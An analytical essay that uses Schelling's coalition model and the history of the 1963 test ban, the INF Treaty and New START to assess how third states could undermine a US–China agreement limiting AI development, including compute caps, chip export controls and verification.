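In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who also wrote on nuclear strategy, models a situation in which each player does better by not holding back, whatever the others do, but also does better the more the others hold back. He uses $k$ for the smallest number of players who, if they hold back and nobody else does, end up better off than if no one had. If $k$ is the whole population, one refusal ruins the agreement. If $k$ is smaller, the members can still benefit, though they resent the outsiders, who benefit more.

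One of Schelling's examples is a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once. Suppose there are 100 owners with one vessel each, and 90 of them agree to operate only a third of the time. Their 30 vessels and the 10 unrestrained ones make 40, so the agreement works. With 120 owners, all of them would have to join, because a single refusal would push the number above 40. The size of $k$ depends on how much the outsiders do. Schelling makes the same point about whaling, where enough unrestrained whalers can make it pointless for anyone else to hold back.

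For fallout, $k$ was two in 1963, because the United States and the Soviet Union had produced nearly all of it. They would have gained from stopping even if Britain had also kept testing.

Schelling assumes for simplicity that all the players are alike, which nuclear powers are not. He also points out that staying out can become more attractive as more players join. For example, a whaler outside an agreement catches more whales when the others cut back. France and China had both decided to build and test nuclear weapons before the treaty existed, so they were not free riders of this kind. *Discounting the free ride* (2009) argues that Britain, France and China could each have relied on a superpower for protection but discounted the value of that protection and paid for their own nuclear forces. The treaty did not give France or China its reason to test, and the original parties could not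 remove that reason by resuming their own tests.

### Why the leaders could not punish France

States that are restraining themselves can try to force others to join them by threatening to end their restraint. Kennedy came close to making such a threat in June 1963, when he pledged not to test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. But resuming tests would have hurt the United States more than France.

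Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that a threat works only if it is severe enough to change the other side's mind and those making it would be better off carrying it out than backing down. Both conditions are easier to meet when only two countries are involved. Barrett's example is Canada and the United States agreeing to clean up the Great Lakes. If one goes back to polluting, the other gains by doing so too, and both know this. As more countries share the benefit, those still cooperating lose more by stopping, so the threat to stop becomes less believable. For example, most countries in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, went ahead after the United States refused to join.

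The 1963 treaty worked between Washington and Moscow in the way Barrett describes for two countries, because each would have answered the other's tests with its own. Neither could sensibly respond to a French test by resuming its own tests. That would have brought back the fallout and released the other superpower from its promise, while France would have continued testing.

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts the things that benefit every country by what it takes to supply them. Some depend on the total of what all countries do, and others on "mutual restraint", or agreement on what states should not do. AI Impacts (2016), a research project, puts climate change in the first group and nuclear non-proliferation in the second. The 1963 treaty was meant to limit both fallout and the spread of weapons. Fallout depends on the total amount of testing, so the United States and the Soviet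 Union could cut most of it by themselves. But their restraint could not make up for China building a bomb, because the spread of weapons depends on what each country does separately. This is a large part of why the treaty did much more about fallout than about the spread of weapons.

Some agreements do put pressure on outsiders. In a review that shares the title of Barrett's book, *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) describes Barrett's comparison of two environmental treaties. Parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and almost every country eventually joined. The Kyoto Protocol had no such penalty. Anomaly thinks the penalty doesn't fully explain the difference, because cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals that destroy ozone but not for fossil fuels.

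The parties to the 1963 treaty did not penalise outsiders, apart from promising not to help them with banned tests. But underground testing was a substitute of the kind Anomaly describes, immediately for the leaders and eventually for France.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple example with made-up numbers shows how a third state's progress can end restraint between two others.

Suppose two leaders each gain 10 points a year from mutual restraint. A third state is not bound and starts 100 steps behind them. It closes $r$ steps a year. Every step it closes costs each leader 0.2 points a year, counting only harm that the leader could avoid by dropping its restraint. (If leaving the agreement would not reduce the harm, the harm is no reason to leave, however great it is.) After $t$ years the yearly loss is

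$$0.2 \times r \times t.$$

Restraint pays until this reaches 10, which happens after $50/r$ years, when the third state has closed half the gap.

If the agreement leaves the leaders a permitted way to improve their weapons by four steps a year, the third state gains on them by only $r - 4$ steps a year.

| Steps the third state closes each year | Restraint ends, with no outlet | Restraint ends, with an outlet worth 4 steps |
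|---|---|---|
| 2 | after 25 years | never |
| 5 | after 10 years | after 50 years |
| 10 | after 5 years | after about 8 years |
| 25 | after 2 years | after about 2 years 5 months |

The outlet makes a great difference against a slow third state but hardly any against a fast one. Schelling's $k$, the smallest number of states that can benefit from restraint when others stay out, starts at two. It rises to three when the two powers lose more from the third state's lack of restraint than they gain from their own. Restraint then benefits them only if the third state joins, which gives that state a veto.

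Three changes to the assumptions matter for the real cases. If the third state wants only a small force and stops after closing 40 steps, the loss never reaches 10 and restraint can last indefinitely. If one leader loses twice as much from each step as the other, the agreement ends after 25 steps, even though the other leader would have stayed. And a leader that needs years to build new weapons may leave well before the loss arrives because it forecasts the loss.

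### Colluding against later arrivals

Leading powers can also try to stop the third state from advancing at all. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the United States and the Soviet Union did this through the NPT. Their game-theoretic model combines two scholarly views of the treaty, as a grand bargain that most states accepted willingly and as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. In the model, the superpowers had to coerce the few states that wanted nuclear weapons whatever others did. They could do this only because most states complied without coercion.

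The superpowers also had to act together. Assessing the theory in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Julia Macdonald explains that collusion let them share the burden and kept either from exploiting the other. If Washington had pressured its allies while Moscow armed its own, the United States would have borne the burden and the Soviet Union would have gained.

In 1963 the two powers were not ready for this, as Harriman had found in Moscow. Coe and Vaynman think the powers changed their minds because newly nuclear allies, chiefly France and China, had proved so disruptive. Scheinman (2021) similarly writes that China's first test "set off alarms" in Washington and led Lyndon Johnson's government to turn from sharing nuclear weapons within NATO to negotiating a worldwide treaty.

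Leopoldo Nuti, an Italian historian who contributed to the same forum, disagrees. He thinks the superpowers came to terms because each could now destroy the other, and that Moscow worried about Germany all along rather than China. Nuti seems right about Moscow, which dismissed American approaches about China in both 1963 and 1964. Coe and Vaynman have a better case about Washington, where policy changed after the Chinese test. If they are right, the holdouts made a stricter regime more likely, though only for other countries, since the NPT let France and China keep their bombs.

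Coe and Vaynman compared how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join the NPT or broke its rules, and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced the spread of weapons. Macdonald asks whether the regime could work under different leaders, particularly whether a rising China would share the Soviet Union's interest in colluding with the United States.

### The missiles that only China could build

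In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. China was not a party and kept building such missiles, most of them with conventional warheads. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told the Senate that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles and that about 95% of them would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

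Both parties had noticed the problem much earlier. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that Russia's neighbours were acquiring missiles that Russia could not have, and that October the American and Russian governments jointly invited other countries to join the ban. Neither government had anything to offer China in return for giving up most of its missile force, and China did not join.

In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Russia denied. In October 2018 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing both the Russian violation and China's freedom to build missiles that the United States could not. The United States based its formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019 on Russia's conduct, and the treaty ended that August.

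It is hard to say which reason counted for more. The United States had lived with the Chinese missiles for many years, and it would have struggled to justify leaving without the Russian violation. But American officials' next steps suggest that China counted for more. The day after the treaty ended, the defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to put missiles of the kind it had banned in Asia, and in 2024 the US Army took a launcher for them to the Philippines. China's missiles probably explain why Washington was so willing to abandon the treaty rather than press Russia to return to it.

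The treaty still allowed ships and aircraft to carry missiles of the same range. That alternative had become less satisfactory as China grew better able to attack ships and air bases in the western Pacific. Mobile launchers on land were cheaper and easier to hide, but the treaty banned them.

### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It was to last ten years and could be extended once, by up to five. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted China to join the negotiations on what would follow the treaty. When American officials met the Russians in Vienna that June, they set out Chinese flags in front of empty chairs. Russia replied that if China's weapons counted, so should those of Britain and France. Joe Biden dropped the demand and extended the treaty in 2021. Two years later Putin suspended Russia's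 participation, which ended the exchange of data, but said Russia would stay within the limits.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, urged Washington to accept, with added verification measures, and to begin talks with Russia and China on capping particular warheads and delivery systems at equal levels. Trump said he wanted a better agreement that included China. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

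China then had roughly 600 warheads in all, well under half of what New START allowed each of the others to deploy. Washington's objection was mostly about China's future arsenal. The Pentagon expected China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, and American planners feared having to deter two large nuclear powers at once. As in the illustration, a forecast was enough to make the leader reconsider. The proposal for equal caps would at least offer China the rank that it and France resented being denied in 1963. But the United States and Russia would have to either make deep cuts or let China catch up.

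The terms of the treaties also made a difference. The 1963 treaty has no end date and continues unless a government leaves. An American president who wanted to leave because of Chinese tests in the 1970s would have had to announce that they endangered the country's supreme interests. New START would end unless both governments acted to replace it, so in 2026 Trump only had to let it expire.

### What was different in 1963

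France and China were far behind in 1963, and the treaty did not narrow the gap. The United States and the Soviet Union kept all their warheads and everything they had learned from several hundred tests. Under the 1987 missile treaty, by contrast, they destroyed a whole class of weapon, so any third state that built one was immediately ahead of them in that class. De Gaulle and Mao complained that the 1963 treaty protected the two powers' advantage. They were largely right, and that protection is one reason the treaty lasted.

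A long lead over the third state is not enough by itself, however, to preserve restraint between two powers. In 2002 George W. Bush took the United States out of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited American and Russian defences against long-range missiles. He cited the danger from terrorists and what he called rogue states, not any Russian violation. North Korea, the most advanced of these states, had not yet exploded a nuclear device or flown a missile that could reliably reach the United States. But Bush wanted missile defences against such states, and the treaty did not allow the ones he planned.

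Resuming atmospheric tests would not have remedied anything France or China did. The original parties suffered some extra fallout from French and Chinese tests, and resuming their own would have multiplied it. They also faced two new nuclear forces, which more American or Soviet atmospheric tests would not have made smaller. They could get everything else they wanted from testing by doing it underground.

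An earlier moratorium had covered underground tests, which the 1963 treaty allowed. According to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, the Soviet Union proposed in March 1958 to stop testing if the United States and Britain did too, and all three stopped seven months later, after hurrying through many tests. By the time the moratorium collapsed in 1961, weapons designers on both sides had gone almost three years without a full test of any kind, so the pressure to resume was much greater than it was after 1963. A treaty banning all tests would have restrained the leading powers far more than the 1963 treaty did, but it would also have given them more reason to leave when China exploded its bomb.

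Another difference is that Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted an agreement after the Cuban crisis, whereas in 2019 and 2026 the United States and Russia were accusing each other of bad faith. This makes it hard to tell how much China was to blame for the later failures. The missile treaty might have survived despite China's arsenal if Russia had kept to it, and New START might have survived if Russia had not invaded Ukraine.

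It also mattered which countries stayed out. In July 1963, Ball correctly forecast that the Soviet Union would remain in the treaty despite French tests, and noted that a French bomb "holds no terrors" for Khrushchev, "as a German bomb might". West Germany was no further ahead than China and had much less interest in testing. If it had been testing bombs in the atmosphere, the Soviet Union might well have decided that its supreme interests were at stake.

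## What the case implies for a US–China agreement on AI

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit its development. Several researchers have drafted or sketched agreements that would go further, and most of them plan for other countries from the start. They are right to, because a third state's refusal would do much more damage to a ban on building more capable AI than French and Chinese refusal did to the 1963 treaty. But the American and Chinese leaders have a means of pressure that Kennedy and Khrushchev lacked, because the most capable AI systems require large numbers of specialised chips that very few companies can make.

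### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Officials held the first of these talks in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

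Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

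Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in November 2024 about human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

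None of this limits how capable either country's AI can become. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two presidents still disagreed about international rules.

Other countries have no part in the dialogue. When a journalist asked on 28 September whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). China took a similar position in 1963, when it answered the test ban by calling for a conference of all heads of government, but this time it is also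 negotiating as one of the two leading powers.

The closest precedent for the incident channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the test ban. France and China could not weaken the hotline by staying out, because it only carried messages between the two capitals. The same is true of the AI channel and states outside the agreement. Those states could more easily weaken the promise about military AI, since both armed forces would worry about a third country's military that let its machines act without waiting for a human.

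### A halt led by the two powers

The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence, AI far smarter than people at every mental task, would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it soon. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards it, possibly for decades. The main limits are:

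1. Nobody may train a model with more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums that chips carry out during training.
2. Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need approval and monitoring. Smaller ones are free.
3. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility.
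4. Governments ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, but allow narrower work such as self-driving cars.

The first limit is strict enough to stop developers from training new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, though they could keep using models they had already trained. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B took about $5 \times 10^{24}$.

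Under the proposal, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that governs the agreement. They could later admit states with significant power or particular influence over AI. Other countries would gain security and access to AI infrastructure by joining. Those that refused would face export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. If an outsider still worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work.

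Scher and colleagues argued in 2025 that a US–China pause on AI development would also have to be enforced in other countries. They estimated that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years".

A ban on superintelligence would have to include the few states that might build it. Some proponents expect nearly all other states to join a coalition led by the United States and China. They may be right, but that would not be enough if one of those few stayed out. More than 90 states signed the 1963 treaty within two months, but France and China did not.

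### Smaller bargains and other starting points

Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers a more modest agreement in *Proving the Negative*. The United States and China would each declare any large training run in advance and let the other monitor it, but both could keep building. Each would gain some warning of what the other was doing. To study verification, Daley models this as a deal between two countries, but he says a real one would depend on other states that host chips, cloud services and parts of a training run.

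These states matter because a company can train a model in a country where it has no offices. Chinese companies can rent computing power in overseas data centres, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to restrict this. Under Daley's agreement, a training run on rented chips in Malaysia, for example, would go undetected unless Malaysia or the data centre's owner reported it. The 1963 treaty dealt with a similar problem by forbidding its parties to take part in banned tests anywhere.

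James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks each additional participant makes agreement harder. He expects the United States to be tempted to negotiate with China alone, but thinks Russia, Europe and perhaps India will want to be involved. He would not begin at the United Nations, because it has too many members. The history of nuclear test bans supports his view that negotiating with many states is difficult. Three governments settled the text of the 1963 treaty in ten days, while dozens of states took more than two years to negotiate the comprehensive ban, which is still not in force.

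But Lewis does not recommend a quick deal between two powers either. He thinks calls for an AI treaty are premature because nobody knows which thresholds would remain useful, and he would rather amend existing agreements such as the ban on biological weapons. He also warns that China might negotiate to slow the United States, and says that in past arms talks China proposed limits on American weapons but not on its own.

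The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues in *AI Dialogue with China* for talks without any treaty. It concludes from two examples that a country which honours an AI agreement would lose out to one that leaves or cheats. The main naval powers limited their battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving, and the others had planned their fleets around limits Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built a huge weapons programme.

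Both examples concern parties to a treaty rather than holdouts, and the 1963 treaty is evidence against generalizing from them. None of its original parties left it or resumed atmospheric testing. They had little to gain from cheating, because others would easily have detected it. The institute's warning therefore applies best to the parts of an AI agreement that are hard to check, such as a ban on research.

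*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) proposes that middle powers start an agreement without the United States or China. Members would commit not to build superintelligence. They would also restrict trade in AI with countries outside the agreement and threaten stronger penalties against any state that pursued superintelligence, including the United States and China. As the group grew, those two countries would have more reason to join. In 1963, by contrast, the leading powers wrote the treaty and then invited everyone else.

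Most of the members could not build frontier AI, so de Gaulle's joke about people promising not to swim the Channel would apply to them. But some control supplies that the leaders need. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. The plan's weakness is that several of these countries rely on the United States for defence, and they would have to risk that protection to force Washington into an agreement it did not want.

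### The states and firms next in line

Almost all the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the capacity in its dataset and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. These shares are approximate because the dataset covered only part of the world's AI chips.

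China is well behind the United States in compute. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. But the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American leaders. A country can therefore get fairly close to the frontier with far less computing power than the leader, at least while it can learn from the leader's work.

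No third state today is in the position China was in in 1963. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, which train their own large models, and the United Arab Emirates and South Korea support national AI efforts. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so the United States could probably bind it without Britain signing the agreement. The Emirates may soon have the most computing power of these countries. In 2025 they and several American companies announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about five times as much as the largest AI data centre operating in 2026. But the campus depends on American chips and export licences.

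The states likely to stay out of a US–China agreement on AI are weaker in one way than France and China were in 1963. France had its own plutonium and China was building its own uranium plant, but these states mostly use chips that they cannot make and that the United States can stop them from buying.

### Whether others can see the work

An atmospheric test was easy to detect from thousands of kilometres away. A frontier training run is partly visible, because thousands of chips need a large building, cooling and a lot of electricity. Daley calls it "a reasonably visible industrial event" and thinks it is sensible to monitor for now. But an outsider can find the building without learning whether the chips inside are training a banned model, answering customers' questions or analysing intelligence.

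This makes AI more like underground testing, which distant observers could not always identify. Daley thinks the problem reinforces itself, because inspectors who check how a country uses its chips also learn how its best laboratories work. The country therefore restricts what they may see, which leaves more doubt about cheating, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Better analysis can worsen the problem because it reveals more secrets from the same data.

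Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided a similar dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. An AI agreement could likewise cover only very large training runs, but developers could then keep improving their models by writing more efficient algorithms or having trained models use more computing power on each answer. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban the research too, even though it is harder to detect than data centres. They would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with the relatively few people who have the skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

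A third state that openly refused to join would not need to hide its work, just as France announced its tests. But Washington and Beijing could still suspect each other of using that state to cheat. In 1963 some senators feared that Moscow would test through China, which did not happen. Such a suspicion would be more reasonable under an AI agreement, because renting chips abroad is far easier than testing a bomb in another country.

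### How quickly followers catch up

China tested a hydrogen bomb almost fifteen years after the United States exploded its first thermonuclear device, and France took a year longer. In AI, the estimated gap for the next developer after China is much shorter, at a couple of years. It may also close faster after a halt, because each year developers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation required falls by a factor of three each year.

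The table shows how that rate would affect a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP if research continued outside the agreement. The last column gives the time a run would take on 16 H100 chips, the largest group that could stay unmonitored under the proposal. These times assume the chips run at 40–50% of the speed Nvidia advertises.

| Years of further research | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100 chips |
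|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{24}$ | 2 to 5 years |
| 1 | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 8 to 20 months |
| 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 3 to 7 months |
| 4 | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 9 to 23 days |

Soon after the fourth year, training such a model would take less than $10^{22}$ FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins. The calculation is rough, since efficiency may not keep improving at the same rate and 16 chips may not have enough memory for some large models. But the possibility of such gains is why the proposal would restrict research as well as chips. Even one country that kept doing research and publishing the results could weaken the limits everywhere, without training a large model itself.

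Followers have two other ways to catch up that France and China lacked. The first is open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers set during training) so that anyone with enough chips can download and modify the model. The second is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an American official called this the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

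Copying helps a follower get close to the leader much more than it helps the follower pass it. If the United States and China stopped improving their models, Mistral or an Emirati laboratory could copy the models already released but would soon have nothing better to copy. It would then need its own research and large training runs to improve further. A halt could therefore slow the outsiders as well as the leaders, and the couple of years that Scher and colleagues estimate might be too short. But the outsiders would still be chasing leaders that had stopped advancing, whereas France and China were chasing two powers that kept testing underground.

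### Whom a third state would harm

French tests put radioactive iodine into other people's food whether or not France ever used a bomb, and Australia could point to the fallout on its territory. Training an AI model does no comparable harm by itself. The danger comes from what the finished system does and how people use it, so a neighbouring country would find it harder to complain before something went wrong.

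How much harm an outsider could do depends on which danger the agreement is meant to prevent. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. If the aim is to reduce such attacks, the United States and China could achieve a lot by themselves, because less capable models from elsewhere would probably do less damage. Similarly, in 1963 the leading nuclear powers could eliminate most fallout even though France and China continued their nuclear programs.

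Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be different if Scher and colleagues are right that "any actor building ASI, anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone." A hundred countries could then keep the agreement and still suffer the full harm from one that did not. In terms of Schelling's coalition model, the smallest group that could gain from lasting restraint would include every state capable of building ASI, and two powers acting alone could gain only a delay.

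People who doubt that superintelligence is near, or that it would be very dangerous, will think a third state's refusal to join is much less serious, but they also have less reason to want a halt. The stronger someone's case for banning superintelligence, the more important it is that the ban include every capable country.

### Whether anyone reaches a point where they can stop

France and China gave up atmospheric testing after they had hydrogen bombs and could test underground. Both gave up all testing in 1996, once they had compact warheads and, in France's case, the data for simulation. They could stop because a small nuclear force was still useful against a larger one.

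AI companies compete for customers, so a model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better one. A company that stopped improving its models would lose business within months. Military planners may also fear falling behind, if they expect the side with better AI to find more weaknesses in the other's computers. Developers therefore have much less reason to decide that their models are good enough.

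Some governments may still want adequate AI rather than the best. A state that wants to run its hospitals and tax offices without depending on foreign companies could be satisfied with a model a year or two old. It could keep using one under the proposed halt, which would allow the use of existing models. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are both open, and both took more computation to train than the proposal would allow. Third states could complain, as France did about the 1963 treaty, that the agreement freezes the leaders' advantage, but they already have copies of some models that it would stop them from training.

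Timing could undermine an agreement. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. A government that believed this might think that the first country to build such AI would stay ahead for good. Like France in 1963, it would then be asked to stop just before the step that mattered most to it. Daley makes the related point that a leading country that expects a lasting monopoly has little reason to warn its rival.

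### Chips as a means of pressure

Kennedy could refuse to help France and Khrushchev could withdraw his specialists from China, but they could not stop either country from obtaining uranium. Control over chips is tighter than control over uranium was. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them using Dutch lithography machines. If these suppliers cut off a third state, it would probably need many years to replace them. Training a frontier model in secret on smuggled chips would also be hard, because it would take thousands of them.

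Washington now uses this control mainly against China. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He added that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would require China, now a target of these controls, to help enforce them. That would be difficult while Washington still restricted Chinese purchases. The restrictions also encourage China to develop its own chips, which it could eventually sell to countries that the United States had cut off. Washington could manage without China's help today, since China does not make enough good chips even for itself. Once it does, no embargo on a third state will work unless both powers take part.

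The events of 1963 give little reason to expect the United States and China to coerce states that stay out of an AI agreement. Khrushchev would not discuss action against China, and Washington did not punish France for de Gaulle's refusal. Each power was reluctant to coerce a state that belonged, or had recently belonged, to its own camp. The United States and China would probably show the same reluctance if the holdout were Russia or the Emirates. The two superpowers did later cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons, but only after France and China had built theirs. If the next AI developer is only two years behind, the United States and China may not have time to learn from experience in the same way.

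Force would be no easier to use than it was against China's nuclear sites in 1964. A data centre is a large and obvious target, but an attacker would have to destroy it before the training run finished, because the owner could copy the finished model to other countries within hours. Even the threat of attack would make little sense against a nuclear-armed holdout such as France or Russia.

An agreement that tracked new chips would need Taiwan's cooperation, but Beijing regards the island as part of China and would object, as it did in 1963, if Taiwan signed as a state. Negotiators would probably have to deal directly with the chipmaker TSMC, or bind it through its American customers and Dutch suppliers.

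### What the leaders could offer

France and China wanted technology and rank, and the 1963 treaty gave them neither. The leaders in AI are better placed to share technology than Kennedy was. He could not help France make compact warheads without angering West Germany and helping to build an independent nuclear force. The United States and China could give other countries supervised access to advanced models and computing power, which would help hospitals and businesses but would not by itself give anyone the means to build better models.

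But the leaders could also take that access away. De Gaulle refused Polaris missiles because he did not want to depend on Washington. Governments that fund their own AI industries today often give a similar reason, that a foreign supplier might raise its prices or cut them off. An offer of access would do little for such a government unless the supply were very hard to interrupt, for instance because the chips were on its own soil. But inspectors would then have to watch more sites, and the country could seize the chips if it decided to leave the agreement.

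Offering other states status would require the United States and China to give up less technology but more control. In the proposed council, the two would start with the same kind of privilege as the original parties to the 1963 treaty, each of which had a veto over amendments. France and China later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised them as equals of the other nuclear powers, but they took 24 years to do so. A council seat might persuade France or the Emirates sooner. India would then ask for one, and so might South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies the agreement would depend on. Each new seat would bring the council closer to the crowded negotiation that Lewis warns about.

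The failure with France in 1963 suggests making such an offer early and in specific terms. Kennedy's letter to de Gaulle came late and was vague. Washington and Beijing could approach the few countries that matter before settling a text, and tell each what it would receive. This would slow the negotiations, but a government that had helped to write the rules would find it harder to call them a plot between two powers.

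### Easier or harder than the test ban

The best argument that an AI agreement would be easier to protect from outsiders is that they depend on the two powers. France and China had the materials, scientists and determination to build hydrogen bombs whatever the superpowers did. Today's third states together have perhaps a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and they mostly cannot make the chips it runs on. They also learn a great deal from models that American and Chinese companies publish. If the two powers stopped releasing better models and cut off the supply of chips, they could hold back everyone else for years without having to persuade them. The superpowers had no such option in 1963 and had to live with two new nuclear forces.

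The argument that an AI agreement would be harder to sustain is that the United States and China could not tolerate its failure. The 1963 treaty survived because French and Chinese tests did the superpowers little harm and because both superpowers could keep improving their own weapons through underground tests. A halt to AI development would leave the United States and China no comparable way to keep advancing. Other states would get closer to catching up each year, while cheaper training made chip controls less effective. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger and expect that leaders might one day weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of "nullifying the agreement and building ASI themselves".

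Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different periods. Control over chips is strongest now and would weaken as China's industry grew and training needed fewer chips, while the danger from outsiders would start small and increase. A two-power halt could therefore probably survive a refusal by France or the Emirates for a few years, provided that Washington and Beijing enforced the chip controls together. Unless those countries joined, it would be very unlikely to last for decades, which its proposers think may be necessary.

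An agreement to declare large training runs would be less fragile, because both leaders could keep working and neither would fall behind a third state by telling the other what it was doing. It would also achieve much less, because the competition would continue, as it did after the 1963 treaty, and declarations alone would not reduce any harm, as that treaty did.
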